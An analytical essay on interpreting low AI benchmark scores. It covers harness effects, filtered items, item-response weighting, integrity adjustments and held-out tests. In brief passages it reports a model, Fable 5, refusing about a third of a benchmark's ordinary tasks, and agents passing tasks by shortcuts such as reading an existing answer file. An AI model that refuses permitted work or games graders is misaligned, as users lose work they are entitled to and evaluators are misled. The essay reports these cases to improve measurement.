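Claude Opus 4.5 had an equally misleading score on an earlier version of the benchmark. It got 42% with the CORE-Agent harness and 78% with Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the team that ran the test, explains that the grader had also rejected correct answers, some of them for tiny differences in rounding. Correcting the grading raised the Claude Code score to 95%. Nobody had noticed these errors when the benchmark was new and the best agents scored around 20%, because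 few agents got far enough to run into them.

Giving every model the same harness doesn't necessarily make a comparison fair. Opus 4.1 scored higher in CORE-Agent (51%) than in Claude Code (42%), while Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code. The team suggests that Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions help weaker models and hinder stronger ones.

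Researchers disagree about how often harnesses matter this much. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the harness often makes more difference than the choice among leading models. Six of those models scored within 4.9 points of each other on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it was switched to Claude Code.

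Dan and colleagues found much smaller effects on their repaired version. Three open models each ran in three harnesses, and the gap between a model's best and worst scores was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, and the choice of harness explained 0.3%. But most of these scores were above 95%, which left little room for a harness to raise them.

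The effect also varies between benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different harnesses agree on the ranking of models, with higher values meaning closer agreement. Agreement was 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web and 0.85 for the hardest version of CORE-Bench. These estimates are imprecise (the interval for OnlineMind2Web was 0.00 to 0.58), but the high figure for CORE-Bench suggests that large reversals like GPT-5.4's are unusual there. A low score from an agent in one harness is decent evidence on some benchmarks and very weak evidence on others.

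### Questions that a model failed before the test existed

A common way to make a new benchmark hard is to run an existing model on a large set of questions and keep only the ones it gets wrong. That model's low score is then a result of the selection. shash42 gives the example of a model that fails 30% of the candidate questions. If the benchmark consists of those questions, the model scores 0%. An equally good new model would score 70% if its mistakes were independent of the first model's.

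In reality, models tend to miss the same questions. Suppose both models have accuracy a on the full set, and the correlation between their results on individual questions is ρ. The second model's expected score on the questions that the first one failed is

a(1 − ρ).

If *a* is 70% and the correlation is 0.5, the second model would score 35%. The first model would score 0%, or a little more if it answers differently on a second attempt, even though it is just as able.

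Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 language models of the time to study automated filtering, which removes test questions that are easy for a chosen model. Filtering lowered every model's score, and stronger filtering models lowered scores more. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking depended on which model was used for filtering, and versions of that model did especially badly.

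The filter also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Faulty questions build up because the filter keeps the questions that a model fails. Suppose 10 of every 100 candidate questions have wrong answer keys, and the model fails all 10 of those plus 9 of the 90 sound questions. The filter then keeps 10 faulty questions and 9 sound ones, so more than half of the finished benchmark is faulty.

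Filtering can also remove all the questions that test a particular skill. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) points out that this happens when the filtering model is good at the skill, even if the skill is essential to the task. A low score on the remaining questions can't show that a model is bad at the task as a whole.

A recent example is a set of 51 hard tasks from the repaired SWE-bench Pro. A task could qualify if at least two of five model families had failed it. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra are tied on the other 591 tasks, but on the hard ones Gemini solves 30 and Astra 46. Any model whose failures helped to choose the tasks has a disadvantage on them. Requiring failures from two families makes the selection less one-sided, so the gap may well reflect a real difference in ability. Dan and colleagues edited the instructions for 39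 of the 51 tasks after choosing them, so some may have qualified because their instructions were unclear.

### How to tell a fault from a lack of ability

The easiest check is to separate wrong answers from missing ones. A tester can count refusals, runs that reached the time limit and answers the grader couldn't read, then recalculate the score without them. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed about 33 of the 642 repaired tasks, and 13 of those failures were runs that reached the 50-minute limit. Some of those 13 might have passed with more time. Refusals can be harder to find. When Claude Code passed a question from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, it recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer.

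Dropping refused questions for only one model would make the comparison unfair, because refusals aren't random. It is better to compare all models on the questions the refusing model answered. The testers behind Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, did this after Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 22.8% on the rest, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8%.

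Reading failed attempts takes longer but can reveal more. METR's evaluation guidelines distinguish real limitations from failures that have a simple, general remedy. A model that misunderstands a difficult technical concept probably has a real limitation, while one that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of its budget left may only need a reminder. A failure is more likely to be fixable if an attentive person without expert knowledge could spot and correct it, or if the model repeatedly errs in the same direction. METR describes these distinctions as informed guesses, not experimental findings.

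A modest sample of failures is often enough to check for faults. If a tester reads 30 failures chosen at random and all of them are real mistakes, faults are unlikely to cause more than about 10% of the model's failures. If faults caused 10% of them, the chance of finding none in 30 would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

Other models' results on the same items help to locate a fault. If no strong model passes an item, the tester should first suspect the test, and check that the official solution passes and an empty answer fails. If nearly every recent model passes, the fault is more likely to be in the model being tested or its harness. METR also recommends comparing success rates with task difficulty. A model should do best on the easiest tasks, so frequent failures on them may mean that the tester hasn't brought out the model's full ability.

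Running the model again in a second harness, preferably its developer's own, tests whether the set-up caused the low score. GPT-5.4 would no longer have scored low on CORE-Bench in such a rerun. On the repaired SWE-bench Pro, Inkling scored 89.9%, 84.1% and 91.6% in the three harnesses, all below Kimi K3's lowest score of 96.0%. The harness affects the size of this gap, but a real difference in ability is the best explanation for the gap that remains.

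Anyone who corrects one model's score should check the other models' scores in the same way. On the leaderboard *CORE-Bench Hard*, Claude Opus 4.5 has a second score of 95.5% because people reviewed its answers by hand. The other models have only automatic scores, which may include some of the same grading errors. Checking only failures also biases the result, since it can raise a score but never lower it. Nadgir and colleagues therefore examined successful runs too, and found 20 tasks in the original benchmark that an agent could pass by taking a shortcut, such as reading the answer from a file that was already there.

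## How to weight benchmarks by difficulty and integrity

Some benchmarks are much better evidence than others, even after testers have repaired broken tasks and replaced bad harnesses. If a model has three scores and one is low, how much each should count depends mainly on how hard the benchmark is for that model and on the benchmark's integrity, meaning how free its scores are of gaming and grading faults.

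### How much a score says about ability

Item response theory, which Land and Bikel used to find wrong answer keys, began as a way to compare students who had taken different exams. Partchev (2004), in *A visual guide to item response theory*, starts with its simplest form, in which each test-taker has an ability θ and each item has a difficulty b. The chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

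Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale. An item's difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of solving it. A model one unit above that level has a 73% chance, and a model three units above has a 95% chance. Land and Bikel's version also multiplies ability minus difficulty (θ − b) by a slope, a, that varies by item.

An item gives more information about ability when its curve is steeper at the test-taker's level, and less when the answer is noisier. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the steepness of this curve and the variance of a right-or-wrong answer are both p(1 − p). Information is the square of the steepness divided by the variance, so it also equals p(1 − p). The total information in a test is the sum over its items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of that total.

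| Expected score | Information per item | Standard error of ability, 100 items | Items needed to match 100 at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.25 | 156 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.33 | 278 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.46 | 526 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 1.01 | 2,525 |

If everything else is equal, a test gives about five times as much information about a model's ability when the model's expected score is 50% as when it is 95%.

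The blog post *a benchmark is a sensor* gives a much larger ratio. It estimates that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would fix a model's place on a general capability scale to within 0.75 points, compared with 4 points for a score of 95%. The 50% score would therefore provide 28 times as much information. This assumes that scores are equally noisy at every level, but the post notes that they are usually less noisy near 0% and 100%. The true ratio is probably between 5 and 28, because wrong answer keys don't become rarer as models approach the ceiling.

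A terrible score on an easy test is still a strong warning, because the formula uses the model's true chance of success. If a model expected to get 95% on 100 sound items gets 50%, its estimated ability is 2.9 units below expectations. The standard error is only 0.2, because the test is most precise when a model has a 50% chance of success.

### Tests that are too hard

The curve is symmetrical, so a score of 5% gives as little information about a model as a score of 95%. Guessing makes low scores even less informative. On a four-choice test, a model that scores 30% can answer only about 7% of the questions without guessing. After allowing for guessing, the test gives about 0.010 of information per item about this model, less than a quarter of what it gives about a model that scores 95%.

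Many items in a large benchmark can be far too easy or far too hard for the models tested on it. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used the answers of 1,000 open models to fit the version of the curve that includes slopes. The items' difficulties ranged from −5.0 to 7.1, but the models' abilities ranged only from −2.0 to 3.1.

Giving the hardest items the most weight is therefore a mistake. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes weighting each question by one divided by its solve rate. Under this scheme, a question that models solve 1% of the time counts 50 times as much as one they solve half the time, although it provides only a twenty-fifth as much information about a typical model. One lucky guess on the harder question could outweigh dozens of correct answers to questions of ordinary difficulty.

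Items within a single benchmark often don't need to be weighted by difficulty. If all items have the same slope and every model takes all of them, the simplest version of the theory ranks the models by their number of correct answers. Weighting changes the order when slopes differ, and *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that the more they differ, the further the fitted ranking departs from a ranking by average accuracy.

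A plain average is also weighted, because the benchmark's makers decided how many easy and hard questions to include. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated the difficulty of the questions in 25 benchmarks, put the estimates on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated how far the questions would have to move, on average, to be evenly spread along it. The distance was at least 0.10 for 10 of the benchmarks.

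Sun and colleagues prove that this distance limits the distortion. If one model's lead over another changes by no more than 50 points per unit of difficulty, a distance of 0.10 can shift the average lead by at most 5 points, which could reverse a small lead but not a large one. They recommend an even spread of difficulty only for people with no particular use in mind. Someone choosing between the best models wants most of the items near those models' level.

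### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The same theory can combine whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They treated each benchmark as one large item with its own difficulty and slope. They then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared error between predicted and real scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them.

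The scores determine only relative positions, since adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any prediction. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of an old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. It includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

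To see whether pooling helps, Ho and colleagues predicted METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The pooled score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average.

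Six single benchmarks beat the pooled score, including FrontierMath at 97%, but none had more than 13 models in common with METR's data, and high figures are easy to get with so few models. The comparison favours pooling but doesn't settle how much it helps. Both measures sped up in 2024, but the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that they may share a measurement artefact instead of confirming each other.

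The current index gives each benchmark its own noise level, which the fit estimates from the data. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a benchmark's standard deviation is σ at an expected score of 50% and shrinks towards both ends in proportion to √(p(1 − p)). The information in one score is then approximately

α² · p(1 − p) / (4σ²),

where α is the slope. A noisy benchmark automatically counts for less, and so does one on which the model scores near 0% or 100%.

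A benchmark's slope can matter more than its difficulty. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. If the two were equally noisy, ARC-AGI would be about seven times as informative about a model at 145. For a model at 170, WeirdML would be almost three times as informative, because ARC-AGI would be nearly saturated.

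Epoch AI says that results on harder benchmarks are more informative about general capability. This is true for strong models until the benchmark gets too hard for them. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because nearly all scores on them are close to zero.

The choice of benchmarks is also a form of weighting. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any questions. Pooling individual items instead can let the largest subjects dominate the result, according to *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026). Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows how much the selection can matter by rating models separately on mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics rating of 160 and a general rating of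 155 does better on mathematics benchmarks than its other results would suggest.

### Four abilities instead of one

One number can't describe every pattern of results. Most people solve nearly all of the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do no better than chance on GPQA, while many models do the reverse. A Bayesian extension of the index from 2026 therefore gives each test-taker four abilities, which its makers call fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. The expected score is

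g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d))),

where g is the guessing rate, d is the difficulty, and each a is how heavily the benchmark draws on one ability.

If one ability explains all benchmark scores, a low score on ARC-AGI lowers the estimate of everything the model can do. If four abilities explain them, the same score mainly lowers the estimate of fluid intelligence, and lowers the estimate of how well the model works as an agent much less. A low score on an old question-answering test such as OpenBookQA mainly lowers the estimate of the fourth ability, which few buyers today care about.

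The extension predicts left-out scores clearly better than the version with one ability, but it has little data to fit. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, which leaves about six per test-taker to estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs found different sets of abilities. They converged on one set with the added assumptions that new releases usually improve on their predecessors and that human experts are at least as good as generalists. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or small models differently. No leading model has taken the tests that best define the fourth ability, so current models' ratings on it come mostly from the assumptions. Adding abilities makes it easier to tell what a low score reflects, but it makes the estimate of each ability less certain.

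### Integrity as error variance

None of these fits knows which benchmarks leaked. One way to include integrity is to add to each benchmark's error variance a term for every way in which its scores could mislead:

v = v(sampling) + v(exposure) + v(faults) + v(tuning).

The benchmark's weight is then 1/v. Each term covers only errors that differ between models.

A score of 85% on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 items, has a sampling variance of 6.4 squared points. Leaks could plausibly put a clean model 0 to 8 points behind an equally able rival, as estimated earlier. If every value in that range is equally likely, leaks add a variance of 8²/12, or 5.3. If faulty items add 1 and uneven tuning adds 4, both of which are guesses, the total is 16.8. The score should then get 38% of the weight that sampling error alone would give it.

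Leaks also raise scores, so someone comparing a clean model with contaminated rivals should add about 4 points, the middle of the range from 0 to 8, to the clean model's score as well as giving that score less weight.

Adding items to a benchmark reduces only the sampling term. MMLU has so many items that its sampling error is almost zero, so its weight depends almost entirely on the other terms. A formula based only on the number of items would give it far too much weight.

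A benchmark's age is a rough guide to exposure, because an older test has had more time to spread across the web. Age needs its own term only if nobody has measured exposure directly, since using both would count the same problem twice. How often developers advertise their results on a benchmark is a reasonable guide to how much they tune their models for it.

Esposito and Zhang handle integrity differently. They add up the separating power of all the items, after a deduction for exposure, and divide the noise by the total. If half of a set of equally useful items leaked completely, the noise variance would quadruple. Losing half the items under ordinary sampling would only double it, so their formula penalizes exposure heavily.

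There is little data on how large the tuning term should be. Ho and colleagues estimated models' capabilities separately from 9 recent benchmarks on which a major developer had published a score and 10 on which none had. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks, at a time when the best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year. The difference was not statistically significant, and its size suggests that the average effect was modest. The effect could still differ widely between models, and the variance should describe those differences.

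### Weighting by what separates the leaders

Another approach ignores the causes and gives weight to benchmarks on which the best models still get different scores. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, does this for a bank that has to screen many models, using published scores for 288 models on 452 benchmarks. The weight is

discrimination × coverage × recency.

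Discrimination is the spread of scores among the ten best models of the past 12 months, coverage is the share of recent models with a score, and recency is higher if the newest models have taken the test. Each factor runs from 0 to 1, so a benchmark with 0.9 for discrimination, 0.2 for coverage and 0.3 for recency gets a weight of only 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. Saturated tests lose their weight automatically, and like the saturation index, the method needs only published scores.

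Hudson expects contaminated benchmarks to lose weight in the same way, but that happens only if the leak helps all the leading models. Suppose ten equally good models would each score 80%, and a leak adds 10 points for five of them. The standard deviation rises from 0 to 5 points, so the benchmark gains weight. Weighting by coverage has a similar problem, since developers have the strongest reason to tune for the tests that everyone reports. It also penalises specialised tests, such as those of regulatory compliance, which Hudson acknowledges as a limitation for a bank.

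The method also ignores how far a low score falls below the others. It treats each benchmark as a series of matches between pairs of models, so losing by a tenth of a point counts as much as losing by 30 points.

The choice of weights had little effect on the overall order of models. Hudson compared four schemes, from equal weights to the full formula, and the rank correlation between any two was above 0.90. In one ranking, the top three models stayed in the top three, but the eighth-place model moved four places when benchmarks were weighted by discrimination alone. Weighting matters most when someone has few scores and one differs from the rest.

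### One low score among three

The following numbers are illustrative. Measure ability in standard deviations from the average of comparable models, and suppose nothing else is known about a model, so the starting estimate is 0 with a variance of 1. It then gets three results:

| Evidence | Ability it suggests | Error variance | Weight (1 / variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0 | 1 | 1 |
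| Easy, gamed benchmark | −2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Hard held-out test A | +0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Hard held-out test B | +0.3 | 0.5 | 2 |

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best estimate is the weighted average:

(0 × 1 − 2 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2) / 7.25 = 2.1 / 7.25 = +0.29.

Without the low score, the weighted average would be 2.6 / 7, or +0.37. A plain average of the three tests is −0.4, which makes a model that is probably above average look clearly below average.

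The low score raises the probability that the model is below average from 16% to 22%.

The result depends on the variance of 4 assigned to the easy benchmark, which is a judgement. With a variance of 1, the estimate falls to +0.08. It reaches zero at a variance of about 0.77, and any lower variance would imply that the model is below average. Reporting this threshold lets readers who would choose a different variance see whether their choice changes the conclusion.

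### What to do with an outlier

A score is an outlier if it is far from the prediction based on the other evidence, relative to the combined uncertainty in the score and the prediction. In the example, the prediction from the other evidence is +0.37, with a variance of 1/7. The low score is 2.37 below that, and the standard deviation of the difference is √(1/7 + 4), or 2.04. The gap is about 1.2 standard deviations, which is unremarkable because this benchmark was already assumed to be imprecise, with a variance of 4.

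If the benchmark had looked as reliable as test A, with an error variance of 0.25, the same score would be 3.8 standard deviations below what was expected. That should happen by chance less than once in 5,000 tests. The weighted average would fall to −0.49, but the assumptions behind it would no longer be believable.

Test errors are usually small but occasionally enormous, as when a filter blocks a third of the questions or a grader can't read the answers. Suppose that 1 test in 20 has a serious fault, which raises its error variance to 9. A score of −2 then raises the chance of a fault from 5% to about 91%, while a score of +0.2 lowers it to about 1%. So a surprising score on a test with a good reputation is a reason to check the test before changing one's opinion of the model.

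If the test turns out to be sound, the score should keep its full weight, because the model may have a real weakness that a single number can't represent. When Ho and colleagues compared predicted and actual scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Deleting those low scores as outliers would have hidden the models' weakness with images.

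### Objections to weighting

Any choice of weights is partly a matter of opinion, including equal weights. Nobody can measure the incentive to tune for a benchmark, and two careful people could easily choose variances of 1 and 4 for the same test. But using equal weights means assuming that an old public test and a new secret one are equally trustworthy, which is usually harder to defend than a rough guess at the difference.

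A more serious worry is that a developer whose model does badly on one test can always find a reason to give that test less weight. The best protection is to write down the weights and the rule for outliers before seeing the model's results, then apply them to every model and to high scores as well as low ones.

Setting the weights before a model comes out only partly protects against bias, because the results of earlier models are public. Someone who knows that a developer's models are usually weak at competition mathematics can give mathematics a low weight before the next model comes out. It helps to have someone with no stake in the result set the weights, and to publish how the ranking changes under other reasonable weights.

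Fixing the weights in advance does nothing about gamed scores that have already distorted the fit. Suppose most models of a certain capability would score 60% on a benchmark, but tuning has raised them to 75%. The fit concludes that the benchmark is easier than it is. An equally capable model that nobody tuned scores 60%, and the benchmark now makes it look weaker by

(ln(0.75 / 0.25) − ln(0.60 / 0.40)) / α = 0.69 / α.

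With a slope of 0.1, that is about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, more than a third of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Scores on other benchmarks reduce the error, but the tuned models' inflated ratings also make the tests they were not tuned for look harder than they are. Epoch AI acknowledges that tuning can inflate its ratings, and reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune more.

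Refitting the index without a suspicious benchmark shows how much that benchmark affects each model. Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, and the estimated yearly progress mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units. That is reassuring about the overall trend, but the estimate for a model with only four or five scores can change much more when one is removed. Refitting also can't detect tuning that raised scores on most of the benchmarks at once.

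## What held-out and multi-benchmark evaluations can support

Tuning that raises a model's scores on most public benchmarks at once is hard to detect from those scores. The usual remedy is a held-out test, but none of the five main ways to build one removes every cause of a misleading low score.

| Design | What it removes | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Rivals' memorised answers | Practice at a known format, faulty items, poor harnesses, refusals | Outsiders can't check the items |
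| Newly written version of an old test | Memorised answers, until the new items spread | Gains from training on similar questions | Paying authors again each time |
| Questions dated after training | Memorised answers, if the tester knows when training data ends | Reworded older questions, editions of unequal difficulty | Constant replacement |
| Private tasks with expert criteria | Memorised answers, and tests that reject good work | Graders' tastes, chance | Many expert hours per task |
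| A user's own tasks | Irrelevance to that user, and most leaks | Chance, the user's own set-up mistakes | The user's time |

GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to GSM8K, could expose models that had memorised the old problems, but not models that did better on both sets because they had trained on similar problems. A question's date alone doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't seen it. Doroshenko lists Kimi K2.6 at 71.7%, third of 26 models, on a set of January 2026 questions from MathArena, a mathematics leaderboard, but a model released in the spring may have been trained on those questions.

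### Hidden puzzles in a known format

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, describes two hidden sets of 120 tasks each for the foundation's ARC-AGI-2 puzzle benchmark. Testers have sent the "semi-private" tasks to commercial models over the internet, so there is some risk that these have leaked. The fully private tasks decide the final scores in ARC Prize's competition and should be free of leaks.

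ARC-AGI-3 tests a model on unfamiliar games whose rules it has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on the benchmark's semi-private set. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) also reports that the model scored 97.5% on the original ARC-AGI-1, so a benchmark can saturate even when its items are hidden.

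Anthropic developed Opus 5 when ARC-AGI-3's puzzle format was already public. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have trained it on similar puzzles, which would not require access to the hidden ones. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. A model that trails Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore be about as good as Opus 5 at unfamiliar games in general.

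Keeping a test set secret does not remove the harness's effect on scores either. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 when run with OpenAI's latest API and two extra settings. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, accepts general settings that every customer can use but not harnesses built for the benchmark. He told critics that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", which he accepts if testers report the settings and the cost. The Decoder reads this as an admission that ARC Prize's own test had disadvantaged OpenAI's model.

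### The price of secrecy

Testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. Anthropic required every user of Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize refused to expose its private test set on those terms, and offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. A developer can store questions without training on them, but an outside tester can't easily check what happens to them, and a leak could spoil the set for later models too. Fable 5 therefore had no score, which isn't evidence that it was bad at the puzzles.

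Private sets also tend to be small. FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition's October 2026 revision of its benchmark of mergeable code, has 132 private tasks. It grades each change with tests and a set of criteria that a language model applies, and a change that fails any blocking check scores zero. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports 46% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42% for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. With 132 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 4.3 points, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 6 points. The 4-point gap is smaller than that, so the three models in second place may be just as good as Claude Opus 5.5.

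The hard part of CritPt v2, a test of research physics, has only 40 questions. Its makers wrote 70, and the testers removed 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the remaining questions and Opus 5.5 scores 61%, but the standard error of that 11-point difference is around 10 points.

Hidden questions can contain errors, as FrontierMath's secret problems did, and outsiders can't check them. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects particularly to the private benchmarks that companies run on their own models. OpenAI announced 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on one called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", without giving any rival's score or explaining how it had vetted the tasks. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with audit results, leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset, all of which a company could publish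 without revealing the questions. Releasing a sample of the questions is another partial remedy. Artificial Analysis did this for its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, and adjusted the sample so that models score about the same on it as on the private questions.

### Twenty tasks of one's own

A large, well-run benchmark can still test work unlike the user's own. *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* discusses DeepSWE, where GPT-5.5 scores 67% and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 54%. GPT-5.5 did better on 57 of the 113 tasks, Opus 4.8 did better on 22, and they tied on 34. Such a lopsided result would be extremely unlikely if the two models were equally good. But only about one of the 113 tasks resembled anything the programmer who wrote the piece had done in the past year, and another coding benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, favoured Anthropic's models. The programmer called the DeepSWE score personally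 meaningless. That is a fair view when choosing between two strong models, but slightly overstated in general, because scores on different coding benchmarks do correlate.

The alternative is to try both models on one's own work. Only tasks where one model succeeds and the other fails help to choose between them. If two equally good models differ on ten tasks, one of them will win at least nine about 2% of the time and at least eight about 11% of the time. If the models differ on half the tasks, about 20 tasks are enough to reveal a big difference but far too few to reveal a small one.

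In *I Tested Claude Fable 5 Against Private Benchmarks It Has Never Seen*, Khallad used bugs from his own projects, which he rebuilt as small broken applications and never published. Fable 5 missed a bug that the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught. This is useful to someone with similar bugs, but it is almost no evidence of which model is better at debugging, because any single disagreement has to favour one of them. Under Anthropic's terms, any private task that a user ran on Fable 5 also stayed on the company's servers for 30 days.

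### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

A composite of several tests reduces both the noise and the influence of any one faulty benchmark. Unlike the Epoch index, which is a statistical fit to scores from many sources, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of tests that one company runs itself. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated and doubled the weight of private, held-out tests to 40%, to make the index harder to game. The revision of 27 October, version 5, raised the share to 60%. It also replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a refined set of 1,000 of its questions and removed three tests, including one of professional tasks based on OpenAI's GDPval. The Artificial Analysis methodology gives these sizes and weights:

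| Test | What the model does | Items | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Works as an agent on long office projects | 91 | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Works as an agent across business apps | 657 | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long documents | 100 | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Works as an agent on open-source code | 132 | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Works as an agent on a command line | 66 | 10% |
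| Terminal-Bench-Science | Works as an agent on scientific research | 70 | 15% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | Recalls facts, or admits not knowing | 3,000 | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | Answers expert-level questions | 1,000 | 10% |

The standard error of the whole index is roughly 1.7 points if each test behaves like a set of independent pass-or-fail items that a model passes half the time. The difference between two models then has a standard error of about 2.4 points. In October, Opus 5.5 ranked first with 58 and GPT-6 Astra second with 57, a gap too small to show which model is better.

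Opus 5.5 led only three of the nine tests, and five other models led the remaining six. Even the best model overall usually scores below another model on several tests, so one such score is weak evidence against it.

Comparing scores on the index can mislead if they come from different versions of the index or different reasoning settings. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) gives that model a score of 62 in early September at its highest reasoning setting, while a later Artificial Analysis page gives it 37 at the same setting because the tests had changed. Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest setting and 35 at its lowest, which costs about a tenth as much.

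The company also warns that the index may not apply directly to every use. Nobody has a reliable method for choosing what goes into such an index. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that developers have a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than anyone has of how to make meaningful benchmarks for frontier models.

### Muse Wonder's 44

Meta launched Muse Wonder and a second version, Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October 2026. Meta's launch post, *Muse Wonder* (2026), calls Muse Wonder a frontier model that "leads on personal and professional agents". Its press release, *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, promises "state-of-the-art performance" on tasks such as handling an insurance claim and making sense of a lease. On 9 November, Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) listed Muse Wonder at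 44. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that month, at 65 and ranks it first of 74 models.

Fable 5.2 is almost certainly ahead of Muse Wonder on the index's agent tests too, so it is very unlikely that the two results differ because Muse Wonder is an excellent agent with poor general knowledge. Agent tests account for 60% of the index. If Muse Wonder had matched Fable 5.2 on those, the whole 21-point gap would have to come from the other 40%, which requires an average deficit of 21 / 0.4, or about 53 points. In October, the best scores on three of those other tests were 72%, 68% and 33%, so Muse Wonder would have had to score close to zero on them.

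Both statements can still be accurate because they are about different things. Meta made its claim in October, before Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. The claim was about personal and professional errands, while the index includes a lot of coding and science but no insurance claims or leases. Meta's claim also covered Muse Wonder Full, while the 44 is for the other version. Artificial Analysis also runs several of the agent tests in its own harness, while Meta's customers can use both versions in Muse Code, Meta's coding agent.

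The independent results only modestly support a broad reading of Meta's claim. On AutomationBench-AA, Muse Wonder and GPT-6 Astra both score about 68%, but Gemini 4 Argon scores 78%, and with 657 tasks that gap is too large to be due to chance. Muse Wonder Full has the top score on GDP.pdf, 33%, but that test involves no agent work, and GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2% on it in September.

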